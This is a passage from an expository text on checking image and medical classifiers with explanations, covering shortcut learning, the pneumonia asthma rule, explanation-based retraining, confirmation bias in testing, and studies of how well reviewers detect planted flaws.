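| The classifier uses a shortcut | The map highlights a hospital's metal marker | Covering the marker changes the output, and accuracy falls at hospitals where markers have nothing to do with disease |
| The explainer is unfaithful | The map highlights an empty corner | Covering the corner makes no difference to the output |
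| The expert's knowledge is incomplete | The map highlights a faint texture that radiologists don't use | Altering the texture changes the output, and the texture also predicts the disease at other hospitals |
| The case is unusual | The map highlights the right side of the chest in a patient whose heart is on the right | The patient's anatomy accounts for the map, and maps for ordinary patients look normal |

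Shortcuts and valid signs that experts don't yet know about are the hardest to tell apart, because both help the classifier on the data at hand. Guo and colleagues treated an unfamiliar pattern from their classifiers as new knowledge when it made sense on inspection, but data from elsewhere would be a better test.

Covering the highlighted area can also mislead the expert. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, tests explainers on a classifier that has learned to label an image "automobile" if it has a white square in the corner. On images with the square, the Grad-CAM map peaked in that corner 100% of the time, and a simple saliency map peaked there 96% of the time. On images without the square, the figures were 92% and 56%. An expert who saw Grad-CAM highlight an empty corner would probably blame the explainer. Covering the corner would seem to confirm this, since there is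 no square to cover. The expert would have to add a white square to discover the shortcut.

A Grad-CAM map doesn't always hint at why a classifier made a mistake. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that recognized sheep by a red square in the training images. It labeled a sheep without the square as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map for that image didn't show why. The cause became clear only when the researchers traced the output back to the training images that had influenced it most.

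People who look for a cause may also find the one they expect. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners use explanations to look for faults in an image classifier. Two-thirds succeeded, but some misread the explanations and identified the wrong fault. Balayn and colleagues attribute these errors to confirmation bias.

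### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate model, made of readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

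The researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The model had learned how asthma patients fare when doctors treat them as emergencies. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients who most needed that treatment.

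Accuracy tests couldn't have exposed this problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. A model that used the asthma rule would score better on that data than one that didn't. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, and it looked wrong even to people without medical training. The doctors could explain the rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients. The rule was part of the model itself, so it couldn't have been an error introduced by a separate explainer.

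The mismatch also changed how the researchers saw the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the same pattern, although they inferred this from the shared data. The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients. But they worried that a network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then predict that pregnancy lowers risk. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one number.

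Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. It adds up risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and doctors can view each score as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the model also showed two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

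Other strange graphs had different causes. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Hospitals had apparently recorded all normal values as zero. Risk seemed to fall after the age of 100, probably because there were so few patients that old. It also jumped at 67, which Caruana and colleagues suggest might be related to retirement, and at 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently. They propose training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. That would show whether the jump is real, but not whether the suggested reason is correct. People can easily think of a plausible reason for almost any pattern.

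Repairing the model also takes medical judgement. Setting the asthma score to zero would mean that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors believed to be false too. Hospitals admitted most of the patients with asthma, so the data can't supply the right value and an expert has to choose one.

Whether the asthma score needs repair depends on what people trust the model to do. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under current care, and asthma patients do die less often under that care.

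### What it costs to dismiss a mismatch

An expert who doesn't look for the cause of a contradiction may reject a classifier's output even when it is right. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, studied 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees who looked for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. They reviewed 50 cases three times, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations. Rejecting correct advice harmed their diagnoses more than following incorrect advice did. Such rejections were associated with high uncertainty, so participants turned down help when they probably needed it most. Annotations reduced the problem, especially for difficult cases with bleeding.

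How often the system is right partly determines whether experts do more harm by rejecting its correct advice or by following its incorrect advice. In Wies and colleagues' skin lesion data, clinicians made 160 errors by rejecting correct advice and 64 by following incorrect advice. But the error rates were similar, at 45% of conflicts where the system was right and 44% of those where it was wrong. Rejecting correct advice caused more errors only because the system was right in more of the conflicts. If a system were usually wrong when it disagreed with clinicians, following its incorrect advice would probably cause more errors.

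These conflicts were about the diagnosis, but a strange explanation can also make people distrust a good classifier. In a study by Han and colleagues, for example, doctors blamed classifiers for implausible heat maps even when a low faithfulness score suggested that the explainer was at fault.

### Correcting a classifier through its explanations

If the classifier does rely on a shortcut, developers can use the expert's objection to retrain it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

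L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- **Right answers.** The first term is the usual penalty for errors. yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to category k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the classifier gives to that category.
- **Right reasons.** A_nd is 1 if the expert has marked feature d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the classifier's log probabilities change when that feature changes slightly. The classifier pays a penalty for being sensitive to marked features and none for being sensitive to the rest.
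- **Small parameters.** The third term discourages large values of the model's internal parameters θ, a common precaution against memorizing the training data.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. In the training data the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test data it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

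The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose. If it is too high, the classifier ignores the labels and does no better than guessing. Developers normally choose such settings by measuring accuracy on held-back data, but that doesn't work if the held-back data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest making the first two terms roughly equal in size.

An expert may also not know which features to mark. For such cases, Ross and colleagues train a series of classifiers, penalizing each for relying on the features that mattered most to the earlier ones, and let an expert choose the one that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits with gray squares, repeating the training once restored normal accuracy.

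Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners*, made correction a continuing exchange. Their method, CAIPI, repeats these steps:

1. Choose an example and show the expert the classifier's output with a LIME explanation.
2. If the output is wrong, ask for the right label. If the output is right but the explanation includes irrelevant features, ask the expert to mark them.
3. Make copies of the example in which the marked features have different values, often random ones, but the label stays the same.
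4. Add the copies to the training data and retrain.

The classifier learns from the copies that the marked features don't predict the label. The method doesn't need the classifier's gradients, so it works for any kind of model.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tested corrections from a simulated user on a classifier trained on pictures of clothing that contained misleading pixels. Without corrections, the classifier got 97% of the training images right but only 48% of the test images. Adding one altered copy of each training image as a correction raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The simulated user never made a mistake, so a real expert might achieve less.

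They also studied a classifier that detected disease in sugar beet leaves with 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. Grad-CAM showed that it relied on the agar gel under the leaf samples. The researchers retrained it with a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, and accuracy fell to 95%. But when they replaced the background in the test images with an average colour, the original classifier scored 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one scored 82%. The ordinary test alone would have suggested that the correction had made the classifier worse. With ordinary colour photographs, as opposed to images that record many more wavelengths, the researchers couldn't fully stop the classifier from using the background.

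### When only the explanation improves

Training a classifier to have better explanations can change the explanations without removing the shortcut. Suppose a classifier adds 50 points to its pneumonia score whenever a metal marker is brighter than a threshold. If the marker in an X-ray is far above the threshold, making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score. The gradient is therefore zero, so a gradient heat map would be dark over the marker, and a training penalty on gradients there would also be zero. But removing the marker would still lower the score by 50 points. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the boundary between two categories.

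Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested how often better explanations come with better behaviour. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that tended to go with one kind of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. They tried several ways of training a network to rely on the clothing instead of the shortcut.

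Methods that act on the explanation, as Ross and colleagues' penalty does, raised the share of the attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Training the network on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. All these gains are somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts. Ross and colleagues' much larger improvement may have been due to their smaller network and simpler images.

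Dembinsky and colleagues also measured what the networks relied on by showing them only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on clothing alone shifted reliance most clearly when the shortcut was a square or a background. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the background is removed.

For the network trained on images with a strongly predictive square, a combination of methods increased both its accuracy and its reliance on the clothing. Its heat maps also moved to the clothing, but they became less faithful, apparently because they moved further than the network's behaviour did. An expert judging by the maps would be right to prefer the new network, but would overestimate how much it had improved.

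A developer who checks a retrained classifier with the same kind of explanation used to train it is likely to get an overly favourable result. Dembinsky and colleagues used gradients during training, and the explanations that improved most were also based on gradients. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, improved less, and less consistently.

### Does giving feedback raise trust?

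*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* found that people who corrected a system's errors trusted it less than people who didn't, whether or not the system improved. The researchers suspect that correcting errors makes them more memorable. If so, the loss of trust is unwarranted, because it doesn't reflect how well the system performs.

Later experiments make this finding less certain. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) expanded the original study, in which people check whether a system has found the faces in photographs. All 107 participants said whether each result was right, and some also redrew the boxes around the faces. The abstract reports that feedback lowered trust, but the difference was not significant in this experiment.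 Those who redrew boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Two of the four groups came from the original study, so this isn't an independent replication.

Honeycutt and colleagues' other two experiments are closer to an expert correcting an explanation. A classifier labeled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that mattered most. Some participants corrected only its labels, others also replaced words in the list, and some gave no feedback. Trust did not differ significantly between these groups, either in the experiment with 144 crowdworkers or in the one with 94 students. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels less like fixing obvious mistakes. That is possible, but the text and image tasks differed in other ways too.

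Giving people a more active role doesn't always improve their decisions either. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information about a security alert to examine, such as packet counts. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster when the assistant made its suggestions all at once. Results were mixed when people and the assistant chose the information together over several rounds.

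In both textbook experiments, participants thought the classifier was becoming more accurate, even if they gave no feedback, although it wasn't. By the last round, the students also rated its word lists as more relevant than they had at the start. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants may have come to accept the system's reasoning as they spent more time with it. Bauer and colleagues found hints of the same process. An expert may therefore stop noticing a mismatch after seeing it often enough, even if nobody has found its cause.

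## How can a check be designed so that it could fail?

People who test an idea only on cases that ought to fit it can keep finding support for it even when it is wrong. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule the numbers followed. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and after each set Wason told them whether it fit the rule. They were told to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

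The rule was that the numbers increase. Six students got it right at the first attempt, while 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up by two. A student with that idea would try sets such as 8, 10, 12, which follow both rules and so can't show which one is correct. The successful students tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, and many of those sets broke a rule they were considering. The others averaged fewer than four sets, most of which fitted the idea they already had.

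Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit positive testing. It fails in Wason's task because every set of numbers that goes up by two also fits the real rule, which is that the numbers increase. An analyst could make the same mistake with Guo and colleagues' PDF classifier. If the analyst believes that it detects malicious JavaScript and looks only at malicious files with JavaScript, the explanations will fit that belief, but they would fit just as well if the classifier reacted to any JavaScript. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to look at harmless files that contain JavaScript.

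Positive testing, which means checking cases that a rule picks out, is often sensible. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 files, and an analyst's rule also picks out 100 files, 82 of them the same. If the analyst tests files that the rule picks out, 18% will prove the rule wrong. Among the other 900 files, only the 18 that the classifier flagged will do so, which is 2%. If a rule picks out as many cases as the classifier flags, and p is that number's share of the total, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose an error as a negative one. Positive tests are therefore better when flagged cases are rare. Klayman and Ha advise choosing the cases most likely to prove the idea wrong, whether or not the rule picks them out.

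Experts strongly prefer positive tests too. In *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists’ Diagnostic Reasoning*, Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) gave 149 licensed psychologists a description of a person whose symptoms could fit either antisocial personality disorder or alcohol use disorder. The psychologists chose the likelier diagnosis, then picked the question they would ask first. Those who suspected antisocial personality disorder could ask whether the person had disregarded other people's rights since the age of 15, which is one of the criteria, or whether a substance use disorder could explain the symptoms. Across all diagnoses, 130 psychologists (92%) picked the question about the diagnosis they had chosen, and 11 picked the question about the alternative. In a second study, psychologists made three such choices in a row, and the shares who picked the question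 about their chosen diagnosis were 90%, 84% and 77%.

Neal and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, because the alternative question could reveal a wrong diagnosis in one step. That is debatable, because a "no" to the question about the criterion would also count heavily against the diagnosis, and a "yes" to the alternative question wouldn't rule it out, since many people have both disorders. The 92% figure shows which question experts tend to ask first, but not that they chose badly.

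Klayman and Ha describe how other researchers made Wason's task much easier by labeling each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of right or wrong. People then looked for a rule behind each label, so they tested both sides of the original rule without meaning to. Similarly, a radiologist could imagine two classifiers, one that detects pneumonia and one that detects hospital markers, and ask which X-rays would tell them apart.

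### Semantic match

Cinà and colleagues' semantic match procedure requires an expert to state an expectation precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong. The expectation takes the form "if A, then B", where A describes the cases it applies to and B describes what the explanation should show in them. In the road-scene example, A is the presence of a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and B is a minimum share of the attribution falling on the crossing. The procedure then computes three quantities.

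- **Validity**, as before, is the proportion of cases satisfying A whose explanations show B.
- **Coherence** is how alike the explanations are. The tester picks a reference case that meets the expectation, measures the distance from its explanation to each of the others, and takes the median. A small median distance means high coherence. Repeating this with other reference cases shows whether the choice mattered.
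- **Discrimination** is how well those distances separate the cases that meet the expectation from those that don't. The measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that a case meeting the expectation is closer to the reference than one that fails it.

Checking only validity can miss a large difference. In this made-up example, the first image is the reference, and B requires at least 30% of the attribution to be on the crossing.

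| | Share on the crossing in five images | Validity | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 90%, 85%, 5%, 5%, 0% | 40% | 85 points |
| Classifier 2 | 40%, 35%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 40% | 15 points |

According to these explanations, Classifier 1 relies on the crossing almost entirely in some images and hardly at all in others, while Classifier 2 always gives it moderate weight. The AUC is a perfect 1 for both. A high AUC is easy to get when the label and the distance come from the same numbers, so it is weak evidence about whether the expectation is true.

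Cinà and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with three features. x₁ and x₂ could be any number, and x₃ was 0 or 1. The outcome was positive whenever x₁x₃ − (1 − x₃)x₁ + x₂ was above zero. This total equals x₁ + x₂ when x₃ is 1 and x₂ − x₁ when x₃ is 0, so x₃ determines whether a higher x₁ raises or lowers the total. For example, if x₁ is −2 and x₂ is 0.5, the total is 2.5 when x₃ is 0 and −1.5 when x₃ is 1.

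Cinà and colleagues trained a random forest on these data and explained it with SHAP. If the forest had learned how x₁ and x₃ interact, a negative x₁ should push the output up when x₃ is 0. The expectation was therefore "if x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0, then the SHAP value of x₁ is positive". The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was 0.20, and one group of explanations lay far from the reference. The cause was x₂, which is not part of the expectation but still counted towards the distance. When they measured distance on x₁ and x₃ alone, the median fell to 0.09 and the AUC was still 0.92. They concluded that the explanations matched the expectation reasonably well.

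The correction was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result. A tester who can adjust the distance or the threshold can often find a version that passes, so a revised expectation needs to be tested on new cases.

### A suspected shortcut and a known one

In one image experiment, a classifier had to judge whether the only red shape in a picture was big or small compared with the other shapes. It was right 91.5% of the time, but SHAP put little of the attribution on the red shape. Cinà and colleagues then widened the set of shapes they expected to receive attribution to include the largest and smallest, because the correct answer depends only on those two and the red one. The three shapes together usually received less than half of the attribution. They concluded that the classifier relied on spurious correlations.

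This is good evidence that something unexpected was happening, but a spurious correlation isn't the only possible explanation. Identifying the largest shape requires comparing it with the others, so some attribution on them is legitimate. A more direct test would be to change the size of a mid-sized shape and see how the output responds.

For a set of photographs, SHAP put a substantial share of the attribution on the objects the classifier was supposed to recognize, which was reassuring.

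The clearest demonstration used language models, and the researchers knew in advance what the explanations should show. They trained one model only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of a passage, and another on questions with answers spread throughout. For the biased model, the first sentence received about half or more of the attribution, wherever the answer was. For the other model, it most often received between 10% and 20%.

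All three measures describe only the explanations, so an explainer that highlighted zebra crossings whatever the classifier did would pass. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure assumes explanations are faithful to the classifier to some degree.

### A protocol for testing before adoption

The steps below add the tests that semantic match lacks. A hospital or security team could ask for them before it adopts a classifier.

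| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Test the explainer on this classifier, for example by removing the highlighted features as Guo and colleagues did. | The explanations misdescribe the classifier. |
| 2. Write down the expected features, the forbidden features and what counts as a match. | The expert finds a reason to accept whatever appears. |
| 3. Draw cases at random, then add hard ones. | Clear examples hide failures on rare or difficult cases. |
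| 4. Mix in unlabeled explanations from a randomized classifier and from one with a planted shortcut. | The expert would approve almost anything. |
| 5. Change a feature in the input and see whether the output changes. | The right area is highlighted for the wrong reason. |
| 6. Measure accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. | The classifier relies on a shortcut that the explanations didn't reveal. |

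The forbidden features in step 2 matter as much as the expected ones, because a radiologist who writes only "the lungs should be highlighted" may accept a map that also highlights a marker. The list should also include a criterion for failure, such as more than 5% of maps having their peak outside the lungs.

The best hard cases for step 3 are ones where a valid sign and a suspected shortcut support different predictions, such as healthy patients whose X-rays have the marker and pneumonia patients whose X-rays don't. The random sample is still needed to put a limit on the likely mismatch rate. The two groups need separate counts, because the mismatch rate among deliberately hard cases can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

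Nobody can read enough individual explanations to reliably find a very rare shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes tables that summarize how much attribution falls on each meaningful part of an image across many cases. The tables showed that a classifier relied on a shortcut that had little effect on its accuracy. An expert could use such a table to choose which cases to inspect.

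### What is a reviewer's approval worth?

Planting flaws in some classifiers lets us measure how well reviewers tell flawed classifiers from sound ones. Suppose a hospital prepares 40 folders, each with explanations from a different classifier. Half of the classifiers rely on a planted marker, and half are sound. Reviewers read each folder and approve or reject the classifier without knowing which kind it is. Rejecting a classifier that relies on the marker is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm.

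An approval is evidence that a classifier is sound only if reviewers approve sound classifiers more often than ones with planted flaws. The likelihood ratio of an approval is (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate), where the false-alarm rate is the share of sound classifiers that reviewers reject and the hit rate is the share of flawed ones they reject.

| | Hits | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Chance that an approved classifier is sound, starting from even odds |
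|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 | 50% |
| Reviewer B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Reviewer C | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 89% |

If the hospital had used only sound classifiers, A and B would have looked equally good and C would have looked worst, even though C's approval is the only one worth much.

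Even 40 folders leave a lot of uncertainty. C missed two of 20 planted classifiers, so at 95% confidence the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. At 32%, C's likelihood ratio would be only 2.5. The rates also apply only to shortcuts like the planted one. A reviewer who always notices a metal marker may still miss a slight difference in sharpness.

A randomized classifier works as a placebo. If reviewers approve its heat maps as often as those of the trained classifier, either the explainer is uninformative or the reviewers can't tell the difference. Either way, the hospital can't rely on their approval. For this comparison, the hospital has to hide the classifiers' outputs, or reviewers will recognize the randomized one by its absurd diagnoses. For the planted classifier, the hospital can limit the review to cases that both kinds of classifier got right.

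The people who prepare the folders also have to check that the classifier learned the planted shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which the target sound tended to occur with a particular background sound, then tested each classifier with and without the background. When dog sounds were paired with clock sounds, the test found no evidence that the classifier had learned the shortcut. A reviewer who approved that classifier would have been right, so it would have been a mistake to count the approval as a miss.

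### How well do people find planted flaws?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw dog photographs, a classifier's predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier, depending on the kind of map, and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

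Participants gave lower ratings to a classifier trained with some wrong labels, with medians of 1 or 2. But they mostly judged it by its predictions, and its heat maps looked much like those of a classifier trained on the correct labels. A review that shows obvious errors next to the explanations may therefore measure how well people spot the errors.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a larger experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and not others. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none:

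- SmoothGrad, a heat map that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image;
- TCAV, which measures how far the output depends on concepts that someone has chosen in advance;
- the training images that most influenced the output.

The table gives the median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
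|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the shortcut classifier, and only when warned. The explanations were of some use, since people who saw them rated the classifier a point lower than people who saw only predictions. But a median rating of 3 is noncommittal and would have been little help to a hospital that needed to make a decision.

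The comparison group saw no explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the content of the heat maps lowered the ratings or whether any strange picture would have made people more doubtful. Adding a group that saw maps from a randomized classifier would have shown which was true.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It evaluates explainers by comparing their explanations of classifiers with and without a shortcut, which shows whether the explanations contain the information needed to detect it. A reviewer who sees only one classifier's explanations may still miss the shortcut.

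Flaws can be hard to find even when the checker has a list of possible ones. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained an image classifier to make 12 false associations, such as labeling photographs that contain a fork as cicadas. They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a planted patch. Most of the methods did not reliably highlight the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

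They then tested nine methods that generate or search for images likely to set off a false association. A thousand people saw the results and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The participants weren't experts, but real faults could be even harder to find because planted associations are usually strong. A follow-up, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), was closer to a real review because it included four associations whose triggers the organizers kept secret. One caused the classifier to label images with spoons as lawn mowers.

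Automated detection has done better in a recent test. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measured how much the image and the text each contributed to the predictions of classifiers that use both. A marker planted in pictures of digits raised the image's average contribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged unusual contributions, which caught every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms.

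Each test group had only 10 or 15 candidate inputs. A method that raises no false alarms in 15 cases could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 18%. The method looks for departures from a classifier's usual behaviour, so it would probably miss a shortcut that the classifier always used.

### Is the review worth doing?

A check needs to compare the hit rates of reviewers who see explanations with those of people who don't. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment in which professional fraud analysts judged real online transactions. The analysts did no better with LIME, SHAP or a third method than with the classifier's score alone. In another experiment, people matched documents as a stand-in for assigning papers to peer reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods believed the highlights helped,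 but their decisions were worse.

These experiments show why reviewers' opinions of the explanations are a poor measure of the protocol's success. They tested decisions about single cases, not the approval of a whole classifier, so they don't show that the protocol would fail.

Experts' time is expensive, so Chen and Talwalkar suggest that researchers first train a program on the information a person would see and test whether it can predict the right answer. For fraud detection, this test gave the same negative result as the experiment with analysts. A hospital could adapt the idea by training a program to separate planted classifiers from sound ones using only their explanations. If the program can't do it, there is little reason to ask radiologists to try.

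### Changing the input

A reviewer who sees an explanation highlight a feature the classifier shouldn't use can still be wrong to reject the classifier. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a tag onto dog photographs and measured how closely plain gradient maps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity score was 0.71 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that didn't, so a reviewer who went by the maps would probably have rejected both.

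They could tell the two classifiers apart by adding the tag to images that lacked it and that the classifier had not assigned to the tag's category. They then counted how many images moved into that category, and called a classifier spurious if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% did.

A hospital could do the same with its marker by pasting it onto 100 X-rays that the classifier labels healthy. If 40 of the labels change to "pneumonia", the classifier relies on the marker a good deal, whatever the heat maps look like. Pasting a plain gray patch of the same size onto the same X-rays would show how many labels change just because part of the image is covered. If the patch changes only three, the marker itself probably accounts for most of the 40.

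Editing the image can also test whether a classifier relies on a valid sign. If radiologists digitally remove the cloudy area from an X-ray and the pneumonia score stays high, the classifier was using something else, even if the cloudy area was the brightest part of the explanation map. Removing the area realistically is harder than pasting in a marker, so a surprising result may need to be checked with a second editing method.

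### Breaking the shortcut

Step 6 doesn't need explanations. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the classifier that had learned to rely on a white square was right 98% of the time on images with the square and 63% of the time on images without it. A classifier trained on images without the square did about equally well on both. An ordinary test set in which the square still correlated with the label would have made the faulty classifier look excellent.

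Dembinsky and colleagues measured the same effect at several strengths. As their planted shortcuts became more predictive in training, an ordinary network's accuracy rose on test images with the same shortcut and fell on images where the shortcut was random. They also calculated "foreground preference", the accuracy on images showing only the object minus the accuracy on images showing only the shortcut. A network that gets 70% right from the clothing alone and 40% from the shortcut alone would score +30 points. If the figures were reversed, it would score −30, and its developers would know that the shortcut dominated.

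If developers suspect that a classifier uses markers on X-rays as a shortcut, they can break the link between markers and diagnoses by pasting markers onto X-rays at random. For shortcuts that nobody suspects, the best they can do is test on data from elsewhere, where the links between markers, scanners and diagnoses are likely to be different. This won't expose a shortcut that works almost everywhere. If dermatologists in every hospital put a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, a classifier that relies on rulers will do well in every hospital. Its accuracy will drop only when it is tested on photographs of harmless moles with rulers beside them.

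## What helps experts keep trust in proportion in daily use?

Even a classifier that passed good tests before adoption will make mistakes, so experts must decide case by case whether to follow it. Calibration in daily use means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An average trust rating can't show whether people do this, because it combines both kinds of case.

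In a made-up example, a radiologist disagrees with a classifier about 100 X-rays, and the classifier is right about 60 of them. The hospital then adds heat maps, and the radiologist disagrees with the classifier about 100 more X-rays.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 10) | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Switches to the classifier's answer when it is right | 36 of 60 (60%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
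| Switches to the classifier's answer when it is wrong | 8 of 40 (20%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 40 points | 10 points |
| Final answers that are right | 68 | 60 |

With heat maps, the radiologist trusts the classifier more and accepts more of its good advice, but becomes much worse at telling good advice from bad. The table leaves out cases where the radiologist and the classifier agreed, because keeping one's own answer then looks the same as following the classifier. In Wies and colleagues' skin lesion data, the two rates differed by only about 12 points.

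Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, similarly measure how often people choose the system's answer when it is right and how often they give the right answer when the system is wrong (error recovery). Most researchers still ask people how much they trust a system. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them through participants' own ratings. Measures of calibration were the least common.

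### Judging the case before seeing the output

A hospital can ask experts to record their own diagnosis before they see the classifier's answer. The experts then form their view independently and have to notice if they change it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested when to show AI suggestions to 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. Each participant judged 12 skin images twice. Some diagnosed alone first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI suggestion. Others diagnosed with the suggestion in view, then reconsidered with it hidden. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with only a confidence figure, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

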